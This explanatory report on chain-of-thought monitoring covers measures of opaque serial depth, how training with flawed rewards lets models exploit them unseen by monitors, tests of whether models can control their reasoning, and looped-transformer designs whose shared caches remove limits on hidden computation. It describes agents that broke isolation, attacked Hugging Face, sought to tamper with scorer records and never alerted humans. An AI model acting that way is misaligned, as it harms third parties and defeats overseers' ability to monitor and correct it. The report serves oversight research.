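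Redwood uses this to forecast how depth will grow. Under a well-known rule for spending training compute efficiently, training data should grow in proportion to active parameters. Compute is roughly the product of the two, so active parameters grow as the square root of compute and depth as its eighth root. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, depth will grow by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years.

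So running the whole stack twice adds as much depth as about three and a half years of ordinary growth. A thousand steps of feedback correspond to ten doublings, or more than thirty years of growth. The forecast assumes that developers keep making the same choices, though Redwood thinks it plausible that the best strategy will be to add depth somewhat faster. Even if the forecast is off by a good deal, long hidden-state feedback would still add more depth than ordinary growth.

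### Where the number misleads

NLS depth counts every step equally, however little happens in it, so it can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each loop adds about 100 steps, and together their 2 × 61 × 100 = 12,200 steps dominate the model's depth. The loops contain no learned parameters, so they can't contribute to the model's reasoning. Without them, the longest path would be only 25% shorter, presumably because other long computations run alongside them.

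Redwood accepts that this is a flaw in its definition, but says a company in DeepSeek's position could easily justify leaving such a loop out, just by disclosing how little computation the loop does and how few learned parameters it uses. Redwood also considers allowing gates that handle 256-bit numbers, so that a whole loop would fit into one step. The model's weights would then have to count as inputs to the circuit, because otherwise small learned parts of the network could also fit into a single gate. Even then, a larger table would bring the problem back. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it, but Redwood has not worked one out.

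Kimi-K3, an open model, is harder to judge. It is unusually deep for its number of layers because it uses a variant of DeltaNet, and the extra steps do involve learned computation on the model's memory. Redwood finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. The measure doesn't capture this difference. An error of this size matters little for the designs that worry Redwood most, because hidden-state feedback can raise depth a thousandfold.

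NLS depth doesn't change if a chain of thought turns into gibberish. Reinforcement learning may fill the text with odd abbreviations or private meanings, but the tokens still count as readable as long as they meet the conditions. Redwood Research chose this deliberately so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins, which is also why it proposes opaque serial depth as a baseline measure for company policies. The drawback is that a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee text that people can follow.

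The number also leaves out the danger of one model learning from another. By imitating a deep model, a shallow one might learn a skill it could not have developed under monitoring, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Redwood therefore wants companies to say when they train a model on the output of one with high depth.

Redwood discusses several stricter or simpler definitions:

- **Requiring legible text.** This would catch gibberish, but developers would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful. They also couldn't know the depth in advance.
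- **Requiring that paraphrasing does no harm.** If a model performs just as well after another system has reworded its reasoning at every step, it probably doesn't depend on hidden codes. This too requires a trained model, and Redwood is unsure how well current models would do.
- **Counting any narrow channel as readable.** Under this rule only the number of bits would matter, which needs far less judgement. Hidden-state feedback would still count as deep. A chain of thought in invented symbols would count as shallow, however, although people might be unable to read it.
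- **Looking only at backpropagation.** Any output would count as readable if training never passed corrections back through it. Redwood thinks this is useful as one condition among several but too easy to get around on its own.

Text diffusion exposes a related weakness in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, which they acknowledge. Suppose one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7". Both are readable, and the depth between them is only one forward pass, but a reader can't tell why the model changed the answer. An ordinary chain of thought tends to include the reasons, because the model learned from people who wrote theirs down.

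Depth also doesn't measure how many models are working together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 deep recurrent models that write to one another in English, then lets them exchange hidden states instead. If they all work in parallel, the longest chain of steps may hardly change, but their separate hidden computations become one that is a thousand times as large.

For this case Redwood proposes a second measure, the total number of arithmetic operations in a group of models that interact without readable tokens. An ordinary model and a deep recurrent one score about the same, because a forward pass over a long text already involves an enormous amount of parallel work. Connecting many models through hidden states multiplies the score. The score also grows much faster than depth as developers build bigger models, so Redwood would use it mainly to detect very large jumps.

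It is also uncertain how closely depth tracks the ability to reason dangerously in secret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Under the usual conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general. Like the other theorems, this one doesn't give the depth at which a particular plan becomes possible.

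Two models of equal depth can also differ in how well they reason without a chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports research at OpenAI in which models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improved this reasoning. A developer could therefore increase a model's hidden reasoning through better pretraining alone, without changing its NLS depth.

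Measuring that ability directly would come closer to what overseers care about. Redwood supports such tests but sees two obstacles to basing a definition on them. The tests need a finished model, and their results depend on how much effort the testers make. A model may not try to answer without its usual written reasoning if the testers make too little effort, while a lot of extra training for the test may give it abilities it would not otherwise have had.

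## Experiments with longer written reasoning

Every leading developer already gives its models more serial steps by training them to write more before they answer. This leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, but researchers can't use theorems or depth calculations to determine whether people can still learn from the text what the model is doing. They have to train models and test whether a monitor can tell from the written reasoning what the models are doing.

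### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common version of it:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem (eight in their experiments), each with a chain of thought and an answer.
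2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It looks only at the answer.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training changes the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely.

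As a formula, the change in the weights is proportional to

Σ*ᵢ* *Aᵢ* Σ*ₜ* ∇ log *p*(token *t* of attempt *i* | question and earlier tokens)

where *Aᵢ* is the advantage of attempt *i* and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

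Under this procedure, chains of thought get longer if longer attempts succeed more often, up to a limit set by the developer, even though the procedure doesn't require longer text. Longer reasoning can improve performance substantially, as gpt-oss-20b's contest results at its three reasoning levels showed.

The second sum in the formula runs over all tokens, including those in the chain of thought, so training changes the reasoning even though nobody grades it. Phrases that tend to come before right answers become more common, whether or not they inform a reader. But the procedure only makes sampled tokens more or less likely. It never backpropagates through a token into the pass that produced it, so the tokens still meet Redwood Research's condition on backpropagation.

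### Summaries and notes

A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the software running it can have the model summarise its work and then start afresh from the summary, or the model can save notes in a file and read them later. A model can work this way for days.

None of this raises opaque serial depth, because only text passes from one stretch of work to the next. A fresh start even removes some hidden information, since the software discards the old KV cache, including whatever the model computed there but didn't write down.

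### Does the reasoning stay informative?

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that many later studies use. Engels and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with a known, limited set of solution paths, and the monitor has to work out which path the model took.
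- Outcome-property tests use questions where the output has a known property, and the monitor looks for signs that the model's decision relied on it.

A common score for monitors multiplies the share of real cases flagged by the share of innocent cases left alone. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags at random averages at most 0.25. But flags from a low-scoring monitor can still be useful, since a monitor that catches 18% of real cases and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.18.

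In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked this score while training two small open models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The reward depended only on accuracy and format. Monitorability usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell slightly. During the first 300 training steps, the best gain over the starting model ranged from 0.06 with training on science questions to 0.17 with training on following instructions. Over the next 500 steps, the score rose another 0.09 with training on a mixture of all subjects but fell 0.04 with training on mathematics. The early figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint.

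The improvement wasn't just a result of the models becoming more capable, since the correlation between task performance and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science questions reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on code. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training helped both models. Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because instruction-following tasks require a model to satisfy explicit constraints.

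The evidence on length is mixed. According to Engels and colleagues, the OpenAI study found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training reduced monitorability. Their smaller model's average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although it solved slightly more problems with the higher limit.

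Both results could be true, because the OpenAI study varied how much a trained model writes, while the other study varied how much a model could write during training. A model may reveal more when it writes more, but also pick up a rambling style if training allows long reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar, but they tested the training limit on only one small model and one set of mathematics problems.

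The difficulty of the training problems had a larger effect. The average score was 0.39 after training on problems that the model usually solved, compared with 0.21 after training on problems that it usually got wrong. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower score to the scarcity of correct attempts, which leaves training with little to reinforce. The finished models were also less monitorable on harder test questions.

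These tests mostly measure whether the model admits to using a hint, and using a hint takes hardly any serial computation. A model that can't solve the problem may simply take the suggested answer. The result therefore mainly reflects the model's propensity to disclose the hint. It is little evidence against the necessity argument, which predicts that a model has to write down more of its reasoning when a task is hard.

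It is also somewhat unclear what a high monitorability score means. In the more monitorable checkpoints, the answer tokens attended more to the prompt and less to the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues warn that the chain of thought may then be a plausible rationalisation that mentions the hint but did not produce the answer. To test this, they replaced the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability score for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

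*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer, and whether a separate verifier could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Reinforcement learning reliably improved both only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that a model that can already do most of a task without written steps gains little from relying on them, so rewarding correct answers doesn't train it to do so.

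### When the reward is wrong

If a program that checks answers has mistakes in it, training can reward something the developer didn't want. To see how this affects chains of thought, Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of each of three open models, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a deliberately flawed reward. The prompts were identical, and neither reward depended on the reasoning.

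| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that followed the flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response from a Gemini model | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

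The ranges cover the three models, and the score is a variant of the one described above. The monitor, a recent OpenAI model, read the instructions and the chain of thought and flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaw. In the length task, models wrote mainly about keeping to the limit and then produced text up to three times too long. An older and weaker monitor did only a little worse, because the chains of thought lacked the information that even a strong monitor would need.

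The contradiction between the prompt and the reward can't be the whole explanation. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the length task hardly changed, going from 0.21 to 0.19. One of the three models became easier to monitor because it listed the many topics it planned to cover, which revealed that its text would be long.

This can happen without the models hiding anything. Training can store a preference for long answers or for one company's responses directly in the weights, and the model then still reasons about the task as the prompt describes it. Something similar happened with the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses. Yan and Hewitt also cite an explanation from *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025). Because one model writes both the graded output and the reasoning, what it learns about one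 can carry over to the other.

These rewards were unusually bad. Two of them always favoured the opposite of the prompt's instructions, while a real grading program would more likely be wrong only occasionally. None of the three behaviours requires a plan. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce bad habits that a monitor misses, but it doesn't show that a model can keep a long chain of reasoning out of its text.

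Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They showed a language model some outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what seemed to earn a high reward. They kept the description that raised an untrained model's reward the most, then repeated the training with it included in half of the prompts. They computed the updates as if the description had not been in the prompt, so the model learned to mention the real objective without being given it. The share of exploits that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%.

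The models still exploited the flawed reward in 79% of cases, compared with 87% before. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. A developer who had such a description could correct the reward, so the method is most useful when correcting it is difficult or when nobody thinks to look at the description.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for disclosing in its chain of thought what influenced its answer. One judge sees only the answer and another sees only the reasoning. This method trains the chain of thought directly, which carries a known risk. Yan and Hewitt cite several experiments in which training against a monitor led models to obscure their reasoning. The proposed method rewards disclosure instead, but a model might still learn to write whatever satisfies the judge.

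### Can a model control what it writes?

Monitoring would be much less useful if models could sanitize their reasoning whenever they suspected someone was reading it. It is hard to get a model to seriously try this, so researchers test something simpler. OpenAI's CoT-Control suite (Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow an instruction about their chain of thought, such as leaving out a certain word or writing in capital letters. Models mostly fail, although they readily follow the same instructions in their final answers. Larger models do better than smaller ones.

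*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found a rather trivial reason for many of the failures, which makes the low scores less reassuring. At the start of its reasoning, the open model Qwen3-32B gives the token "Okay" a probability of 99.89%. An instruction to write differently lowers this only to 99.40%. If the instruction was to use capital letters, "Okay" already breaks it, and the model usually continues in the same way.

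When Van Deventer and colleagues prevented the model from using its usual opening words, average compliance over eight kinds of instruction rose from 8% to 25%. Adding an example to the prompt raised it to 49%. Another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, went from 3% to 37% with both changes. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, complied 50% of the time with neither change. So a low score may partly reflect a habit from training. Van Deventer and colleagues also cite work in which a little further training raised the scores, which suggests that a developer could remove this protection accidentally.

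Some kinds of control over written reasoning matter more for monitoring than others. Leaving out information might help a model hide something, but adding a marker to every sentence wouldn't. In a comparison of twelve models, those that were good at adding things or changing the style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out (average correlation −0.29). Skill at adding and restyling mostly went with higher monitorability, while skill at leaving things out often went with lower monitorability. An overall control score can therefore rise for harmless reasons, or stay flat while the more worrying skill improves. This evidence is thin, since only two of the eight instructions involved leaving something out and the correlations come from only twelve models.

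### What agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which AI agents had to break into practice programs through specified security flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought. METR evaluates AI systems, and one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research.

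The reasoning revealed motives that would have been hard to infer from the actions alone. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly aimed to find out how the automated scorer worked. Only about 30 were mainly after solutions or the records of other agents, although stealing the answers to their tasks would have been the obvious guess at their motive. METR had an AI system do this classification and didn't have time to check it carefully.

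The agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the record of their actions, because they believed an automated scorer would read it. They didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with full access would have seen too. METR doesn't know why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to worry about graders reading them. If that is right, the incident is some evidence that leaving the reasoning ungraded keeps it candid.

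Candid reasoning was sometimes hard to read. The nearly perfect legibility scores from Emmons and colleagues were for answers to set problems, but the agents in this incident often wrote in clipped fragments that METR found hard to interpret without a lot of context. When the investigators paraphrased passages for publication, they had to mark some parts as unclear.

Length was also a problem, because the more a model writes, the more its overseers depend on other models to read it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read them. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the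 models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled the investigators.

The incident also involved written memory. One agent that was running out of budget wrote up its findings for a successor on the same task. The successor then directed hundreds of other agents. Investigators could follow much of this because it was written down. They decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, and most of the others were damaged or incomplete.

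### Behaviour that researchers bring about

In all of these studies except the Hugging Face case, the experimenters caused the behaviour that the monitor had to find. This can make monitoring look more effective than it is. Yan and Hewitt point out that when a hint in the prompt causes the misbehaviour, the chain of thought often mentions the hint, so a monitor can succeed just by spotting the same words in both places. They therefore used identical prompts, and their monitor did poorly.

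Tests of control have a different weakness: how well a model writes in capital letters when asked may not predict how well it would hide something for reasons of its own. Van Deventer and colleagues cite one attempt to connect the two abilities, in which Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about monitoring. Models with better control of their reasoning were more likely to obscure it afterwards, but only some tests of control predicted this. Being able to start every sentence in a prescribed way did, while being able to change the case of letters did not.

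The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent several days pursuing aims that nobody had given them. But METR studied these transcripts because the agents' actions had already exposed them, so the case can't show how often a monitor would miss an agent that reasoned less openly. METR also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. The agents may have rarely thought about it, or they may not have needed to write such thoughts down.

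The necessity argument is about tasks that a model can't do without writing, but most of the tests above leave the model an easier way to reach an answer. Xiong and colleagues cite a closer test by Emmons and colleagues, in which models were easier to monitor when tasks required multi-step computation. Models with more layers, loops or hidden-state feedback would need writing for fewer tasks.

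## Experiments with looped transformers

Looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times per token, date back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, but the detailed evidence comes from smaller models whose developers have published the design.

### How a looped model works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. A forward pass has four stages:

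1. Two opening layers turn the text into hidden states, *e*.
2. The software creates a second set of hidden states, *s*₀, and fills it with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers takes in *e* and *s*₀ and puts out a new state, *s*₁. The same block then takes in *e* and *s*₁ and puts out *s*₂, and so on for *r* loops.
4. Two closing layers turn the last state into a probability for every possible next token.

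In symbols:

*e* = Opening(text)

*sᵢ* = Block(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁) for *i* = 1, 2, …, *r*

probabilities = Closing(*sᵣ*)

Huginn has only eight layers with their own weights, but it loops four of them *r* times, so each forward pass runs 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers in sequence. With 32 loops, that makes 132 layers.

The block receives *e* again in every loop, and an old method for finding square roots shows why this helps. To find the square root of 2, start with any positive guess, divide 2 by it, and take the average of the guess and the result. Repeating this from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Every round applies the same rule and needs the original number, 2, to determine which root to find. The first guess hardly matters. Similarly, Huginn's hidden states followed much the same paths from different random starting points.

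Geiping and colleagues wanted the model to work with different numbers of loops, so they picked the number at random for each training step. The average was 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. Backpropagating through all the loops would have taken too much memory, so they backpropagated through only the last eight. The opening layers were still updated at every training step, because their output enters every loop.

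### Where extra loops help

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished model solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32, writing out its working in both cases. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it got 23% right with four loops (no better than guessing), 32.5% with eight and 38.2% with 32.

The number of useful loops depended on how much material the model had to work through. Without examples in the prompt, its science scores levelled off after 8 to 12 loops. With one example they kept rising until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32. On another test, which mostly asks for scientific facts, doubling the loops from 16 to 32 made no difference.

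In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities investigated this difference between knowing facts and using them. Their looped models are called Ouro. In one experiment, they trained small models to memorise invented biographies. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter, with or without loops.

In another experiment, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing out intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11% right. A model that ran its three layers four times got 92%, while an ordinary 12-layer model, which does as much computing per token, got 35%. The models were tiny and had a limited training budget, so the exact gap may not mean much. But the task is relevant to monitoring because it consists of steps that a model would otherwise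 have to write out.

The full-size Ouro models showed the same pattern. Going from one loop to four raised accuracy from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics questions, but only from 36% to 39% on questions about global facts.

The gains shrink as the loops add up. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested four-layer models with 1 to 12 loops and found that a simple formula fits their accuracy:

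accuracy = α log(depth) + β

Here depth is the number of layers times the number of loops, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, increasing depth from 4 to 8 helps as much as increasing it from 24 to 48. Ordinary models with more layers follow the same kind of curve. On simple reasoning tasks, the curve for looped models was 1.19 times as steep.

### How many loops a trained model can use

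Zhu and colleagues trained the final Ouro models with four loops and then tried other loop counts. The table shows the percentage of problems from the 2025 AIME contest solved by the versions trained to write out their reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

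Both models scored best near the number of loops they were trained with, and the larger one lost half its score by the eighth loop. Huginn tolerates more loops, presumably because the loop counts in its training were chosen at random and included high ones. Geiping and colleagues tested it with up to 64 loops.

Ouro can also vary the number of loops it runs for each token. After each loop, a small added component called an exit gate outputs a probability of stopping there, and the software stops once the cumulative probability of having stopped passes a threshold. For example, if the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first three loops, the cumulative probability is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.8 the token gets three loops. On a broad test of knowledge, Ouro 1.4B scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four.

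If later loops predict better during training, the gate sends more tokens to them, so they get more training and improve further, until every token uses the maximum number of loops. Zhu and colleagues counteracted this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that the published code for Ouro computes all four loops anyway and then selects one, so it doesn't save computation.

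### How much computing looping saves

Published experiments with looped models don't support computing savings as large as the 50% to 90% reported in the press, at least when the comparison is fair.

Looping saves parameters. A model that runs 22 layers twice needs half as many layer weights as one with 44 separate layers, and Huginn with 32 loops has 94% fewer layers than an ordinary model of the same depth. The 50% to 90% figure may refer to savings of this kind. But each loop takes as much computation as the same number of separate layers would.

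Comparisons between finished models can also make looping look very efficient. Ouro 1.4B does about as well as Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model that trained on nearly five times as many tokens. By a rough count that treats each loop as a full set of parameters and multiplies the total by the number of training tokens, Ouro took less than half as much computing to train. But the two models learned from different data, and Ouro's later training was heavy on mathematics and code. By the same count, Huginn took about as much computing to train as OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary open model, but it solved 35% of the GSM8K problems while OLMo-2 solved 62%. Geiping and colleagues caution that Huginn's data mixture was largely untested and that they didn't lower the learning rate at the end of training, which developers usually do.

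Controlled experiments avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same 20 billion tokens. One model in each pair reused its layers, while the other had the same depth in separate layers. Looping saved no computation in these tests, and the model with separate layers scored higher in every pair, by about 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points at two loops and 2.5 to 3.9 at four.

The separate layers also gave those models more parameters, though, and a looped model can get extra parameters with less added computation. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper on SMELT, a design that runs the middle half of its layers twice. To offset the computation added by the second pass, the researchers made the hidden states narrower. They then restored the number of parameters by giving this mixture-of-experts model more alternative feed-forward blocks, which add little computation. They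 estimated from fitted curves that SMELT needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute than an ordinary model to predict text equally well.

| Model | Size | Loops in training | Loops usable afterwards | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* | 4 layers | 1 to 12 | Not tested separately | On simple reasoning, more loops helped slightly more than more layers |
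| Huginn | 3.5B | 32 on average | Up to 64 | No comparison at equal compute |
| Ouro | 1.4B and 2.6B | 8 at first, then 4 | Best at 3 to 5 | Separate layers did better at equal compute |
| Parcae | Up to 1.3B | Random counts | Little gain from 4 to 8 | Better than ordinary models with equal parameters and data, but more compute |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | 2 | 2 | A third loop helped a little but cost too much |
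| SMELT | Up to 54B | 2 | 2 | 6.8% to 18% less training compute |

### Why large models have used few loops

One reason is that looped models are hard to train. The first full-scale run of Huginn soon stalled because each loop mixed the positions together a little more, until their hidden states were nearly identical and the model predicted the same thing at every position. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop and did equally well with 1 loop and 32. The third run worked, with a different arrangement of the normalisation steps and a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). All of these designs had seemed fine in small models.

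Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops. The error jumped suddenly at times, so they cut the number to four, which they thought would keep small disturbances from growing from one loop to the next.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced much of this instability to one part of the update. They wrote a loop as

*hₜ*₊₁ = *A* *hₜ* + *B* *e* + (everything nonlinear)

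where *hₜ* is the hidden state after *t* loops, *A* controls how much of it carries over, and *B* controls how much of the original input comes back in. If *A* multiplies some component of the state by 1.1 each time, that component is 21 times as large after 32 loops and almost 450 times as large after 64. If the factor is below 1, the old contribution fades. Earlier designs either fixed the factor at exactly 1 or left training free to push it higher, and the runs that failed were the ones in which it had reached 1 or more.

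Parcae writes each factor as the exponential of a negative number, so it lies between 0 and 1. Prairie and colleagues tested five learning rates. A standard looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a looped model with extra normalisation trained at the lowest two, and Parcae trained at all five.

This may remove one obstacle to using more loops, but adding loops still brings diminishing returns. When Prairie and colleagues converted a 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped model, its prediction error fell from 3.28 with one loop to 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Their scaling experiments suggest that developers with a fixed number of parameters and a growing compute budget should increase the number of loops and the amount of training data together.

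Loops also add to a model's running time and memory use at inference. Each extra loop is another full pass through the shared block, and it can't begin until the previous pass has finished (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). If every loop stores its own keys and values, the KV cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. Running the whole stack once more takes about as long as generating one more token, so a developer can use the same time for either extra loops or a longer chain of thought.

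*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on school mathematics. Even with more loops, the model did much worse when told to answer without any working than when it wrote out its reasoning. With written reasoning, it scored between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the answers had to follow the required format.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, uses two loops. According to Raschka, its developers chose two because they found that more loops brought small gains but made training slower and less stable.

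Long written reasoning and looping can also interfere with each other during training. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, but the software for generating attempts quickly was designed for models in which every token takes the same path, and Ouro's exit gate broke that assumption. Training with exactly four loops ran smoothly but didn't improve the model, perhaps because a model this small had little left to gain after its earlier training.

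### What looping does to the chain of thought

A looped model can still write out its reasoning. The Ouro versions in the contest table learned from millions of worked solutions, and they needed both written reasoning and loops to do well.

Each loop the model can use lets it do more computation between written tokens, which reduces what it has to write down. A small, fixed number of loops only has the same effect as adding layers, so by itself it doesn't create a new kind of problem for monitoring.

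Raschka doubts that looping obscures reasoning much. He observes that more capable models generally write less for the same result. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, yet few people consider Sol much less interpretable because of this. The comparison shows that a shorter chain of thought isn't evidence of looping, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, since a larger model may also write less by doing more of the computation in its hidden states.

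Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's reasoning, by which they mean the hidden states after each loop, is more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing and decoded a provisional answer after every loop. The answers after the second and fourth loops matched on only 361 of 1,000 pairs, which they take as a sign that the later loops help determine the answer instead of justifying a decision already made.

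That number is hard to interpret. Two random guesses would agree on about half of the pairs, so the second loop may simply have favoured one answer and the fourth loop the other. Even if the later loops do useful computation, this wouldn't help someone who reads only the text, because the model would be revising its answer several times before writing anything.

The same paper found that more loops made Ouro less likely to give harmful answers to dangerous requests, even at five to eight loops, where its other scores had begun to fall. This result covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether a monitor could detect a model that was hiding its intentions. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Geiping and colleagues tested a monitor on a looped model's chain of thought.

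### The number of loops as a setting

An ordinary model's depth is fixed by its architecture. In Huginn, whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops. Increasing it from 32 to 64 raises the depth from 132 layers to 260 without changing the weights.

Safety test results therefore apply only to the number of loops used in the test. Huginn solves no school mathematics problems with one loop, but the same weights solve a third of them with 32 loops. So far, raising the number well beyond the training range has helped little or done harm, as Ouro's results show, but a developer could also continue training with more loops. Zhu and colleagues reduced Ouro's number of loops partway through training and kept the weights, and Parcae's results suggest that an increase might be feasible too.

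The number of loops can vary from token to token. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping when its predictions had almost stopped changing between loops. It took about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. For one unsafe request, the hidden states took especially long to settle at the key part of the question. A developer who recorded the number of loops for each token could see where a model did most of its hidden computation, but not what the computation was about.

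### When loops share a cache

Looping a block of layers is comparable to stacking more layers only if each loop keeps its own keys and values. The third loop at a new token then attends to what the third loop computed at earlier tokens. With 32 loops, the chain of hidden computation in Huginn is therefore at most 132 layers long, however much text the model generates.

Storing 32 sets of keys and values takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues tried having loops share storage. If there is room for four sets, the fifth loop overwrites the first loop's set, the sixth overwrites the second's, and so on. After 32 loops, only the sets from loops 29 to 32 remain. Huginn did no worse on a conversation test with this arrangement than with a full cache.

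At the next token, the first loop reads the first place, which holds what loop 29 computed at the previous token. The model can build on this result for 28 more loops, until loop 29 stores a new one for the token after that. Each token can therefore add 28 loops of four layers each, or 112 layers, to the hidden chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 112,000 layers long, although no token went through more than 32 loops. The text the model writes along the way could be about something unrelated to the hidden chain.

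Zhu and colleagues found a similar saving for Ouro. They kept only one set of keys and values for each token that the model generated and compared the results with a full cache:

| Keys and values kept | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| First loop only | 18.7% | 8.4% |
| Last loop only | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Average of all four | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Keeping only the first loop's results would have preserved the limit on hidden depth, because nothing from a later loop could return to an earlier one, but it failed badly. Keeping only the last loop's results worked almost perfectly but removes the limit. In Ouro 1.4B, which has 24 layers, each new token can then add three loops, or 72 layers, to the chain. Zhu and colleagues present this only as a way to use a quarter of the memory. Developers who want to save memory therefore have a reason to choose the version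 that is worse for monitoring.

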